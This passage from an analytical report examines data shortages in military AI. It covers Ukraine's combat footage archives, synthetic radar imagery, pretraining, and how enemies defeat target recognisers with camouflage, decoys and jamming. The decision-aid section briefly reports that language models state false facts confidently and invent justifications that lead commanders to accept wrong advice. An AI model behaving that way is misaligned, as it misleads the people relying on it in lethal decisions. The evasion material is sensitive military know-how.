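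Labelling five million frames at 30 seconds each would take about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for 23 people. Almost anyone can label everyday images for a photo app, but a person who labels secret infrared footage needs a security clearance and must be able to tell one armoured vehicle from another when both are a few pixels wide. Some methods learn without labels, but GAO cites Defense Department documents that describe them as less predictable and more challenging.

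Secrecy also limits who can train on the data. ComplexDiscovery's *The War on Data* quotes a report from NATO's cyber defence centre saying that real military data tend to be highly classified and may be too few to train a model adequately. Some of this secrecy is justified. C4ISRNET's opinion article *Want better AI for the DoD?* (2021) acknowledges that an opponent who obtained the training images could use them to work out how to deceive the model. It also says that some data requests took whole seasons even when senior leaders made them, and that labelling firms sometimes claimed ownership of data they had labelled for the government. A writer in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, estimates that analysts spend up to 80 per cent of their time finding, obtaining and cleaning data. The estimate is based on conversations with analysts, so it is better evidence that the complaint is common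 than that the figure is exact.

Officials told GAO that each part of the department developed AI in isolation, which made it harder to share data and tools. The department planned contracts for labelling and other data preparation, under which the government would own the results. It also planned a shared development platform with a data catalogue. By July 2021 the platform had 100 users and seven projects. GAO judged it too early to say whether these measures would work. Two years later, the Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still found data work in "vertical silos" and called access to data the central obstacle.

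GAO's evidence comes mostly from interviews, and the audit does not measure how many images any programme had or needed. It does show that part of the shortage comes from poor management, which money and orders could fix. Better management would give developers more images of past operations. Sharing images between services could also make the collection more representative if, say, the Army had the snow scenes that the Air Force lacked, but it could not supply pictures of an enemy that no service has filmed.

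### Data volume as a national advantage

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that total data volume is the wrong measure of a country's advantage in military AI, because data help only with the applications they suit. The paper examined the United States and China to test the common comparison of data to oil, which suggests that the country with the most data will win. That comparison appears to favor China, which has 1.4 billion people, extensive surveillance and access to private companies' data.

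According to CSET, a country gains an advantage in an application by being first to reach the "experimentation phase", when it has stored, cleaned and labelled the data for that application and optimised them for training. A country with less raw data can get there first. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also rejected the comparison of data to oil. He preferred to think of data as mineral ore, according to War on the Rocks.

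CSET also argued that commercial data would do little for military operations, because military data needs are specific to the environment and commercial data and models transfer poorly to military tasks. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the paper, gives the example of a self-driving tank on shell-pocked ground, which would gain nothing from civilian traffic data. This is probably too strong as a general rule, since a driving model could learn to recognise pedestrians from civilian traffic data even if it learned nothing about craters.

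If useful data must match the environment, an army's footage from past wars may also be of limited use in its next one. CSET said newer methods might reduce the need for large real-world datasets, but was unsure whether they would suit military needs. One candidate is synthetic data, which UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) considers as a response to the shortage of varied and relevant real data.

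Goldman and Grossman argue in *From Data to Victory* (2026) that militaries are running "the wrong race" by hurrying to deploy AI as models grow on ever larger data sets. They want armed forces to compete instead in collecting and processing data, building models and putting them into military systems. Data volume matters in that competition too, but it is only one part.

### Ukraine's combat archives

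Ukraine has done more than any other country to relieve the shortage of combat images. In January 2026 its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system that would let allies train software on Ukrainian data. The Decoder reports that the country had by then recorded millions of hours of drone footage. The ministry opened a training platform to allies in March. Fedorov described millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, continually updated, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. Ukrainian companies can also use the platform, according to StartupCafe's *Ucraina va oferi date reale de război startup-urilor de apărare*.

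Britain signed an agreement on 24 August for access to Avengers AI Labs, Ukraine's AI training platform for drone technology. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) describes more than five million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. The labelled objects include tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and Shahed attack drones. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but Livingstone reports that no foreign country had previously had access to the training infrastructure. *Danish Military Joins Ukraine's AI Lab* (Teige, 2026) reports that Denmark's new military AI centre has since signed an access agreement with the Ukrainian ministry.

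The terms are meant to meet both developers' need for data and Ukraine's need for secrecy. The ministry removes identifying details and delays the release of data to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Up to a dozen British firms will be able to train models on the platform, but they cannot download the dataset, which stays inside Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Ukraine also keeps control of the data, which Fedorov has called one of the country's "cards" in dealings with other governments.

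Five million frames would make only about 56 hours of video at 25 frames per second, a tiny part of an archive of millions of hours. A careful selection from many flights can still be more useful than a long unbroken recording. Annotators can label only what they notice, which is a more serious limitation. If a crew camouflages a vehicle so well that nobody sees it, the vehicle goes unlabeled and counts as background, and a model trained on such frames learns to ignore similar vehicles.

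According to the Ukrainian ministry, systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). This claim is hard to interpret because "help identify" may include targets that a drone operator would have found anyway, and without a false-alarm rate, readers cannot calculate what share of the alarms are correct.

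The 70 per cent figure also comes from the same war as the training images. A British unit facing Russian forces in the Baltic states would meet much of the same equipment, but in a landscape with more forest than southern Ukraine. In a war over Taiwan, nearly all the ships, uniforms, vehicles and backgrounds would be different. The most comparable measurement is Shaya's test on civilian vehicles, in which a radar recogniser lost most of its accuracy in new scenes. A model that uses drone video might lose more or less accuracy than that. An ally could find out by testing a model trained on Avengers data on a few hundred labelled images from its own likely theatre.

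The Ukrainian data therefore greatly reduce the shortage of combat images, and they include the smoke, damage and concealment that exercises lack. But they cover one war, recorded mainly by Ukraine's own drones and sensors, and can become outdated during that war as Russian forces change their equipment and tactics.

### The argument of *Known Unknowns*

Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR report, drew conclusions from these shortages for the safety and legality of autonomous weapons. Four kinds of data problem are common, according to a digest of UNIDIR's work that he co-wrote, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021):

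- **Incomplete data:** the system lacks information that it needs, for example because a building hides part of a street.
- **Low-quality data:** the information is there but poor, as when dust covers a lens.
- **Incorrect or false data:** the information is wrong, perhaps because an enemy transmits a false location.
- **Discrepancies between development and deployment:** in other words, distributional shift.

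An autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with those used to develop and test it. Because conflict is harsh, changeable and adversarial, some of the data will not meet these conditions. Popular Science quotes the report's claim that battlefield data will always vary more than the "limited sample" used to build and verify a system. Developers therefore cannot expect a system to always perform in the field as it did in tests.

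Holland Michel argues that tests cannot cover every problem a complex system might meet in a complex environment, so some failures will first appear in use. He calls these failures "known unknowns" because people can know that they will happen but not what they will be. In UNIDIR's press release for the report (UNIDIR, 2021), he says that autonomous systems are unique among complex weapons because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". One error can also cause others. He gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports that civilians are unlikely to be in an area, and soldiers who then act on the report without time to check it.

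In a legal review, a state checks whether it can use a new weapon lawfully. According to Spazian and colleagues, reviewers of an autonomous weapon would have to predict how it will perform where the military plans to use it, and model how it could fail. Reviewers would also have to check that the training and test environments closely match the planned one, and judge whether the people involved could anticipate or respond to problems. Existing test methods are not good enough for this, and if the system keeps learning, reviewers may have to repeat the work.

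Spazian and colleagues reason that if a review gives a military no specific reason to expect a certain data problem, the military would not have to plan for it and could not reasonably be blamed for failing to do so if the problem caused harm. Yet all autonomous systems fail, so the military could have anticipated some harm. They call this the "known unknowns" paradox and leave open how the law should resolve it.

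### Whether incomplete data make failures unforeseeable

People can anticipate a kind of failure, or how often it will happen, without being able to predict each instance. An army cannot predict when a given radio will break, for example, but it can estimate how many will break in a month and buy spares. Similarly, incomplete data make it impossible to list every failure of a recogniser in advance, but they do not by themselves prevent anyone from anticipating the kinds of failure it will have.

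Developers often know what is missing from their data. If they trained a detector on desert data, they can expect trouble in snow without testing it there. A reviewer could also predict specific errors without a test, as Popular Science does when it describes an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people. The article says soldiers would have no reason to suspect this error if it had never appeared in testing, but an error's absence from testing is weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen it.

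People can also anticipate a failure without understanding its cause. Cummings (2026) writes that the largest category of self-driving car crashes involves possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist and another vehicle hits it from behind. Half of self-driving car crashes are such rear-end collisions, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. The causes remain uncertain, though shadows and low sun may contribute. A company that put such a car on the road today could not claim that phantom braking was unforeseeable, because self-driving cars have driven on public roads for years and people have counted the crashes. An armed force may have no such record when a war begins.

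With a large random sample, the Good–Turing method can estimate the chance that the next item is of a kind not yet seen. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. If 10,000 images include 50 kinds of object that each appear once, about 0.5 per cent of further images will show a new kind. Like any test result, the estimate holds only for images from the same source, and the share could be far higher in a new theatre.

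Holland Michel's argument is stronger for combinations of conditions. Ten conditions such as season, angle and camouflage, with four settings each, give more than a million combinations. A tester might list every condition and still not guess which combination will make the model fail. Some shortcuts are also hard to guess. Few people would have predicted that Shaya's networks would associate a steep radar view with particular types of vehicle. Incomplete data therefore make many individual failures unforeseeable, but this is much less often true of the broad kinds of failure.

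Known gaps in training data therefore narrow the legal paradox. A military that knows its detector was never trained on snow has a specific reason to expect errors there, even if it tested only in the desert. If the law excused every failure that testing had not revealed, states would have an incentive to test less. A state could avoid this by requiring developers to record which terrains, seasons, sensors and opponents their training data cover, and requiring commanders to compare that record with each planned mission. Nobody could then call a failure in conditions missing from the record unforeseeable, though harm from a shortcut that the model had learned and no one had noticed would still raise the problem that Holland Michel describes.

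## Synthetic data and pretrained models as substitutes for battlefield data

A developer who knows that a training set lacks examples of snow or an enemy's new launcher can try to fill the gap before a war starts. One way is to generate synthetic data, which are images or other records produced by a computer rather than a sensor. Another is to take a model already trained on millions of civilian images and adapt it with whatever military examples exist. Both methods can greatly reduce the number of battlefield images needed for training, but they depend on what people already know about the vehicle, the sensor and the enemy.

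### How developers make synthetic images

To make synthetic camera images, developers place a 3D model of a vehicle in a virtual landscape, choose the light, weather and camera position, and render the image much as a video game would. The program can label the image automatically because the developers specified where the vehicle is. In UNIDIR's 2023 primer on synthetic data, Harry Deng describes a drone that flies high and therefore films only from steep angles. Its footage may be useless for a drone that flies low, but developers can render the same vehicles from any height.

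Radar images require a different calculation. A simulator traces virtual rays as they bounce between the model's hull, its turret and the ground, and adds up the echoes that return to the radar. Solving the full equations for electromagnetic waves would take too long for thousands of images, so fast simulators use simplified formulas for how each surface reflects the waves.

Generative models learn from example images to produce new ones. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training continues until the second network can no longer tell the difference. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new images from noise. Deng reports that diffusion models have largely displaced GANs.

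A generative model cannot add facts that its examples lack. Let W stand for the appearance of a new launcher, D for all the data on which the generator trained, and S for its output. If S depends on W only through D, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is the information that one quantity provides about another. If D provides no information about the launcher, neither does S, however realistic the pictures look. GANs that make simulated radar images look more real have a similar limit. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, recall their earlier finding that a GAN could not refine images of vehicle types missing from its training set.

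A physics simulator can do better here because it uses other information, namely the laws of reflection and a three-dimensional model of the launcher. Analysts might build such a model from a few photographs. If they get the shape wrong, every simulated image will contain the mistake.

Deng argued that synthetic data is cheap, comes with labels, and lets developers balance a lopsided collection or add rare situations, such as people stranded on roofs in a flood. It might also let allies share training data without sharing secret recordings. That benefit depends on the method, because diffusion models protect the privacy of their training images less well than GANs do. Deng wrote that synthetic data was "not a silver bullet" and that its military use was still mostly experimental.

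### Where the gap between simulated and real images comes from

Deng calls the difference between synthetic data and the world the "reality gap", and notes that sophisticated models often learn to exploit small discrepancies. For example, if a simulator draws one vehicle's edges slightly too sharply, a network can learn to identify the vehicle by that sharpness, which real images lack. Testing on more images from the same simulator would not expose the problem, because they would have the same sharp edges.

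Part of the gap comes from simplified physics, and part from what developers leave out of the scene. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, written by the dataset's creators, gives examples. Their simulated ground is level, evenly rough and empty, whereas real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and several kinds of soil. Their simulated vehicles lack the dents, dirt and manufacturing differences of real ones. Because the radar's wavelength is only about three centimetres, details as small as an open hatch can change the echo.

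More accurate physics does not always reduce the gap between simulated and real data, because it takes computing time that developers could use to simulate more varied conditions. A slow, accurate simulator may cover too few conditions, while a faster, cruder one may cover many but produce data unlike anything a radar would record.

### The SAMPLE experiment

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to isolate the effect of simulation. It pairs real radar images, mostly from MSTAR, with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles and with the same radar settings. The researchers used photographs from the original radar collection to position doors, hatches and equipment correctly on the computer models. The public part contains 1,345 pairs covering ten vehicle types.

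In the usual trial with the SAMPLE dataset, a network trains on 806 simulated images at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and is then tested on 539 real images at 17 degrees. According to the SAMPLE paper, an ordinary network classified real images almost perfectly after training on real ones, but suffered "a dramatic performance hit" after training only on simulated ones. Since the simulated images matched the real ones in vehicles, angles and radar settings, the simulation itself must account for most of the drop in performance.

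A network trained on real images represented the simulated and real images of most vehicles as neighbouring groups that did not quite overlap. The simulated images therefore contained much of the information a network needs to recognise the vehicles, but a network trained only on simulated images did not learn to rely on that information.

*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) narrowed the gap by combining several techniques that help networks cope with unfamiliar images. Several combinations reached almost 95 per cent on the real images without training on any. *IRASNet* (2024) lists 95.06 and 94.62 per cent for two earlier methods. With 539 test images, a score of 95 per cent has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the difference between those two methods means little.

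These scores depend on conditions that an armed force would rarely have. Camus and colleagues report that the accuracy of these methods fell to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable setting. They object that SAMPLE's computer models match the individual vehicles in the test too closely, and that its compass directions run only from 10 to 80 degrees, which leaves out views from straight ahead or directly to the side. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) adds that SAMPLE's creators shifted the real images so that each vehicle sits exactly where it does in the simulated image. This alignment is difficult without a matching simulated image.

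Camus and colleagues develop a rival method, so they stand to gain from these criticisms, but anyone can check the angles and the alignment. SAMPLE is still useful for studying simulation because its creators removed so many other differences. For the same reason, 95 per cent accuracy on SAMPLE is a poor predictor of accuracy against vehicles whose positions and hatch and fuel tank configurations nobody knows in advance.

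According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the uniform ground in the simulated images also produces speckle and clutter visibly different from those of the real ground. Kechagias-Stamatis warned in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* that SAMPLE may share MSTAR's problem of similar backgrounds in training and test images. A network trained on simulated images cannot learn the quirks of the real MSTAR ground, which a network trained on real images can use as a shortcut.

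### Simulated radar without detailed knowledge of the test vehicles

Camus and colleagues work at Scalian, a French company that develops radar simulators, and the French defence ministry funded their research. They tried to make the test more realistic by using one ready-made computer model from the internet for each vehicle type, with generic materials and no adjustment to match the test vehicles. They simulated the ten standard MSTAR vehicles at three depression angles and every half degree of compass direction, for a total of 21,600 images. The test used 3,203 real images from all directions, including variants of two of the vehicles.

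Their training method changes the simulated images in two ways. It randomly varies the image resolution, sensor noise, background and position of the vehicle, so that the network cannot rely on any one setting of the simulator. Researchers call this domain randomisation. The method also alters images so as to raise the network's error. If x is an image and L the training error, the altered image is

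x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The formula changes each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error. Training on the altered images discourages the network from depending on faint patterns, including those that exist only in the simulation.

In the 2025 experiment, networks trained on images from an older simulator scored 80.6 per cent on the real images, and those trained on images from a newer one scored 86.4 per cent. The vehicle models and training method were the same, so the difference of almost six points came from the choice of simulator alone. Training on both sets raised the score to 87.9 per cent, with about 50 more images correct than with the newer simulator alone. The researchers suggest that the simulators' errors partly compensate for each other.

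The average accuracy does not show that the networks labelled 20.4 per cent of the T-72 images as T-62s, another Soviet tank of similar size. If both count as "main battle tank", accuracy on the combined class is 92.1 per cent. Whether this confusion matters depends on the task. Accuracy on the ZIL-131 truck was also below average, at about 84 per cent, and mistaking a truck for a combat vehicle could be more serious.

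In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) then changed only the simulated ground. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it, so the surface affects how the vehicle itself appears. The table gives the average accuracy of individual networks on the real images.

| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on real images |
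|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Flat ground | 79.4% |
| Gently undulating ground, the worst of nine rough surfaces | 82.3% |
| Moderately rough bare soil, the best of the nine | 86.4% |
| Random mixture of all nine | 86.5% |

The researchers could identify the best surface only by testing on real images. The mixture did equally well without that knowledge, which makes it more useful to a developer who cannot inspect the enemy's terrain. Averaging five networks raised the mixture's score to 87 per cent. More precise ray tracing, with each ray representing one square millimetre instead of one square centimetre, increased the computing time from about seven minutes to seven hours without improving accuracy.

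An accuracy of 87 per cent still means 13 errors in 100, compared with about one in 100 for networks trained on real MSTAR images. Part of the difference is that real training images usually show the same individual vehicles as the test images. The background probably explains less of it, since Shaya's network did almost as well with only the centre of each real image.

The results also come from a narrow range of real conditions, because MSTAR's vehicles stood on similar ground. The test therefore cannot show whether training on a simulated mixture prepares a network for a town or a forest. In a separate test on simulated grounds, networks trained on one surface lost about 3.7 points on other surfaces, and training on the mixture avoided most of that loss. Because the training and test images were both simulated, this shows only that the networks can handle variations the simulator represents.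 Camus and colleagues report similar results from a blind trial with different vehicles and a different radar, but they give no figures.

Simulation can thus supply many views of a vehicle whose shape is known, including views that no aircraft has recorded. It cannot show the shape of an unknown vehicle or how a crew will hide it. Camus and colleagues suggest using real images mainly to adjust the simulator and check the finished model. A few hundred real images can be useful for this even when they are too few for training. With 300 independent images, an accuracy of 87 per cent has a standard error of about two points. That is small enough to distinguish such a model from one that scores 66 per cent, at least in the conditions in which the images were taken.

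### How pretraining reduces the need for examples

Transfer learning reuses what a model learned on one task for another. An image network converts a picture x into a list of numbers φ(x) that describe edges, textures and shapes, then computes a score for each class k as wₖ · φ(x) + bₖ, where training determines the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ. Developers can train φ on millions of civilian photographs, keep it fixed and learn only the weights and constants from military images. They can also fine-tune the whole network, which means adjusting it slightly.

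DenseNet121, the network that Camus and colleagues used, has roughly eight million adjustable values. Its list φ(x) has 1,024 numbers, so a new final layer for ten vehicle types has only 10 × 1,024 + 10 = 10,250 adjustable values. Because this layer has far fewer values to determine, it can be trained on fewer examples than the full network, provided that φ already separates the vehicles.

The hypothetical detector that works over steppe and forest had an error rate of 2 per cent plus 200/√n percentage points on terrain in its training set, where n is the number of training images of that terrain. If pretraining reduced the second term to 50/√n, 25 forest images would give the same 12 per cent error rate as 400 did without it. Pretraining would not change the detector's 60 per cent error rate on terrain missing from both the civilian and the military images.

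### Whether pretraining answers the older warnings

Pretraining weakens the assumption, made in much of the literature on scarce military data, that each application needs its own large labelled collection. GAO's 2022 example of submarine recognition, for instance, called for many labelled images of different submarines. But public photographs include thousands of tanks at parades, in museums and in the war in Ukraine, so a general-purpose model may have learned to recognise a T-72 before a military developer adds any pictures. For ordinary colour images, CSET's 2020 claim that commercial data and models transfer poorly to military tasks now looks too broad.

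The argument is weaker for sensors and viewpoints unlike those of most civilian photographs, which show objects in visible light from near the ground. An infrared camera records heat, so a running engine may be brighter than the rest of the vehicle and painted markings may vanish. A radar image is mostly dark, with a few very bright points. If φ gives the same list of numbers for two vehicles in such images, no choice of weights can distinguish them. Developers would then have to retrain φ, which takes more military data.

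Deng describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment showing that even a change of viewpoint can affect a classifier's performance. The classifier, trained on ground-level pictures, did worse on views from directly above people, buildings and tanks, and improved as the camera moved away and the view became less steep. The researchers thought the training pictures might be a reason and concluded that the model needed more aerial images.

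Pretraining on simulated radar images could help where photographs do not, but the results are mixed. In *Graph pretraining approach to utilize synthetic data for SAR ATR*, Parks, Gauch and colleagues (2024) assumed that developers had few real radar images and tried two natural ways of transferring knowledge from simulated ones. Neither solved the problem, so they proposed a different form of pretraining. Pretraining on real radar images does not guarantee good performance either. SARATR-X was pretrained on a large set of them but did worse than Shaya's own network on new scenes.

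These radar results show that a large pretraining set may not cover a new sensor or scene, but they do not show how well a current general-purpose model would recognise vehicles in drone video or infrared images. Secrecy adds a further limit, because a company that trains on public images has no pictures of a submarine that its owner has never shown and no recordings from a classified sensor. Pretraining therefore works well for a shortage of examples when the public data resemble the military task, but helps much less when the missing examples concern an enemy's hidden equipment or wartime behaviour.

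### Language models as decision aids

Language models take pretraining furthest. They learn from huge collections of text, including military history and doctrine, and developers now offer them to commanders for summarising intelligence and proposing courses of action. In April 2025, CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and two colleagues, reviewed these tools alongside other decision-support systems, including some that use computer vision. It concentrated on the operational level of war, where commanders coordinate units, supplies and artillery.

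The review asks commanders to first establish what a tool is for. A narrow tool that identifies sniper blind spots in an image is easier to test than a chatbot that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to drones. Some companies have demonstrated such a chatbot as an all-purpose "battle buddy". Its conversational style can make it seem competent at tasks nobody has tested it on. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues argued in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that operators without clear boundaries are likely to use such tools for tasks they were not validated for.

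A tool that suits one user may also be unsafe for another. CSET gives the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. A senior commander who lacks the officer's knowledge of the situation might not notice an invented fact or a missing warning sign in the same summary.

The review distinguishes training data about physical systems from training data about human decisions. Engineers can simulate a missile's path because they understand its physics and can test the simulation, but they have no comparable model of how an enemy commander will react. Even a system that can draw on vast amounts of news and social media may have at most a few hundred examples of an outcome such as an uprising.

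Suppose a tool can learn from 30 past operations that resemble a planned one, and 20 of them succeeded. The observed success rate is 67 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 50 and 84 per cent. That range assumes that the next operation comes from the same distribution as the past ones. More text about the same 30 operations might explain them better, but it would not increase the sample size.

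In UNIDIR's primer, Deng is more hopeful about simulated behaviour and suggests using agent-based models, in which simulated people or units follow rules and interact, to prepare forces for unexpected situations. These models can reveal consequences their designers did not foresee, such as two sensible orders blocking the same road, but the simulated enemy still follows the designers' rules. Deng's proposal is more useful for testing whether commanders' own plans can cope with several possibilities than for predicting what a real enemy will do, where CSET's caution is more convincing.

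Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Someone who has watched thousands of fair coin tosses knows that heads comes up about half the time, but still cannot predict the next toss. An opponent's choice can also be undetermined until the opponent makes it. The review therefore concludes that commanders must keep using their own judgment.

However, people do not always judge a machine's advice well. Language models can state false information confidently and invent reasons for a recommendation, and the review cites research showing that such explanations can make users more willing to accept wrong advice. Users may also trust an automated system over their own senses. Better models may have reduced false statements since April 2025, but a fluent justification can still hide a lack of evidence about the enemy.

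*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. This is strong evidence of a gain in speed and labour, but it does not measure how many targets were correct. If pressure to save time and staff leads a commander to remove the people who would have checked the results, errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

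CSET's recommendations concern how armed forces use the technology, not the technology itself. CSET recommends that commanders authorise a tool for a particular time, place and purpose, and withdraw it when changed conditions could affect its performance. Operators should train on the tool's limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly and record software errors and user mistakes. The review did not test whether these measures reduce errors, but they would give later developers a record of how the tool performed in actual operations, which neither a simulator nor a pretrained model can supply.

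## How an adversary changes the data a model sees

Developers who simulate a battlefield can vary the season, the terrain and the camera angle, but they have to guess what the enemy will do once the model is in use. Weather and terrain change without regard to the model, while an enemy watches which vehicles get hit and looks for conditions in which the model fails.

### Average accuracy and the enemy's choice

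Natural shifts are often gradual. The National Academies cite landscapes changing in satellite images and dirt building up on a sensor as examples. Even an update to a sensor's software can alter the data.

Let d_c be the share of targets that a detector finds in condition c, and w_c the share of past targets that were in that condition. A test on past data estimates the average detection rate, the sum of w_c·d_c over all conditions. In a war, the enemy largely sets the weights w_c. If it could freely put every vehicle in the condition where the detector does worst, the detection rate would be the smallest d_c. The past average can't be lower than that, so it overstates the detection rate against such an enemy unless the detector does equally well in every condition. The enemy can also create conditions that past data do not contain, which may lower the minimum further.

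A real enemy does not know the values of d_c, and every change it makes takes effort. Wartime accuracy therefore usually lies between the average and the minimum, depending on how quickly and easily the enemy can adapt.

### A game with two detectors

Suppose an army can search for vehicles with either of two detectors, and the enemy can leave its vehicles uncovered or hide them under camouflage nets. The table gives invented detection rates.

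| | Bare vehicles found | Netted vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 30% |
| Detector B | 50% | 70% |

Suppose model A finds 90 per cent of vehicles without nets and 30 per cent of those with nets, while model B finds 50 per cent and 70 per cent respectively. If one vehicle in ten has a net, A finds 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent of all vehicles and B finds 52 per cent, so any test on past data would favour A. Once the enemy nets every vehicle, A finds 30 per cent, and the army can switch to B to find 70 per cent. If the enemy then removes the nets, B's rate drops to 50 per cent and A is the better choice again, so the cycle can repeat.

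The army can escape the cycle by choosing between A and B at random. If it uses A for a share p of its searches, it finds 50 + 40p per cent of bare vehicles and 70 − 40p per cent of netted ones. Both rates are 60 per cent when p is a quarter, so this mix guarantees 60 per cent whatever the enemy does. No other share guarantees as much, because a higher p lowers the rate for netted vehicles and a lower p lowers the rate for bare ones. The enemy can hold the army to 60 per cent by netting half its vehicles, since A and B then each find 60 per cent.

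The army gives up some detections for this guarantee. While only one vehicle in ten has a net, the random mixture finds 60 per cent of vehicles and A alone would find 84 per cent. Even if the enemy then netted every vehicle at once and the army never switched, A alone would find more over the whole war, provided the enemy took longer than about 56 per cent of the war to react. An army that expects a slow opponent can therefore reasonably start with A.

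The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both sides know all four rates. In practice, the army can measure the rates for nets only if it thought of nets beforehand.
- The enemy does not know which detector is in use. If it did, it would net its vehicles against A and uncover them against B, and the mixture would find only 45 per cent. B alone would guarantee 50.
- The enemy has only two options. If some third cover cut both detectors to 20 per cent, no mixture could guarantee more than 20.
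- Nets cost the enemy nothing, and false alarms cost the army nothing.
- The army cannot run both detectors at once. If it could, and their misses were independent, the pair would find 95 per cent of bare vehicles and 79 per cent of netted ones, but would also raise more false alarms.

CSET gives similar advice about machine learning in cyber defence, where persistent attackers exploit the trade-offs defenders make between accuracy and robustness. It recommends using several different systems, including some that do not rely on machine learning.

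The mix of vehicles can change even if the enemy doesn't understand the detector or react to it. Suppose the army uses A to search for 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them with nets, and destroys every vehicle it finds. The first search leaves 90 bare vehicles and 70 netted ones, so 44 per cent of the survivors have nets. The second leaves 9 bare and 49 netted, or 84 per cent with nets. A's detection rate falls from 84 per cent in the first search to 64 per cent in the second and 39 per cent in the third. The rate falls faster if crews copy the survivors.

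### Camouflage, decoys, armour, tactics and jamming

A camouflage net breaks up a tank's outline, hides its shadow and covers its painted metal with something that looks more like foliage. The correct label is still "tank", so this is covariate shift. A thick net may make the image unlike anything in the training set. The effect depends on the sensor, since a net that hides a tank from an ordinary camera may do little to hide its hot engine from an infrared one.

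Extra armour can have the same effect by accident. Crews weld metal cages over their turrets to stop drone warheads, but a cage also makes the vehicle taller and gives it new edges. A recogniser that relied on the turret's outline may no longer recognise the vehicle. In radar images, the cage adds many reflecting surfaces.

Decoys cause false alarms rather than missed targets. Suppose an enemy with 100 tanks sets out 200 dummies that look the same from the air, and a detector flags 90 per cent of both. Of its 270 alarms, 180 are for dummies. A test that counted only the tanks found would show no loss, because the detector still finds 90 per cent of them. An image that used to show a tank now usually shows a dummy, which is concept drift. If the dummies look enough like tanks, retraining on the same kind of image cannot separate the two, and the army needs other information, such as heat or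 movement.

New tactics change how often each condition occurs. If an enemy stops driving in columns and moves single vehicles under trees, more of its vehicles appear where the detector performs worst, and they appear without the neighbouring vehicles that a model may have learned to use as a clue. Each image then contains fewer targets, so precision falls as well. Soldiers who switch to civilian cars also cause concept drift.

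Jamming can act on the sensor or on the radio link. Noise directed at a radar lowers the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. A jammed video link loses frames or delivers them in coarse blocks, which look different from the clean footage developers usually train on. False satellite-navigation signals leave the picture intact but can attach the wrong position to it, so a shell may land in the wrong place even when the model detects the target correctly.

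The enemy can use all these measures without a copy of the model or access to its training data, which distinguishes them from data poisoning and from pixel patterns calculated to fool a particular model. Many of these measures are much older than machine learning, and crews adopt them to deceive or survive human opponents.

### The Marines' test

Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* has a well-known account of Marines who set out to evade a recogniser. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* identifies the system as part of DARPA's Squad X programme. According to DARPA's *Squad X*, the programme aims to give infantry squads new sensors and autonomous systems that make them more aware of their surroundings.

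According to Business Insider, a DARPA team spent six days with a group of Marines to improve a robot. Eight Marines then tried to touch the robot, which was in the middle of a traffic circle, without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they approached under a cardboard box, and another walked up dressed in fir branches. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that the robot detected none of them.

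HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* says developers had trained the algorithm to detect humans walking. A man under a box should still be labeled "human", but the box changed his shape and movement, so the Marines had deliberately produced covariate shift. They did it within a day and needed only some idea of what the system looked for.

Scharre heard the story from one participant, and the press accounts describe the methods of only five of the eight Marines. They also give no detection rate for people who approached normally and no count of false alarms, so the test cannot show how much accuracy the system lost. It does show that ordinary soldiers, given a reason to look, can quickly find conditions that developers did not cover. It also suggests that a method that defeats a model can fail against a person, since anyone at the traffic circle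 could have heard the giggling.

### Countermeasures in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the two armies adapt to each other's drones in combat. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of both sides' strike missions. Most unmanned systems depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and if jamming cuts it, most of them fall or drift off course.

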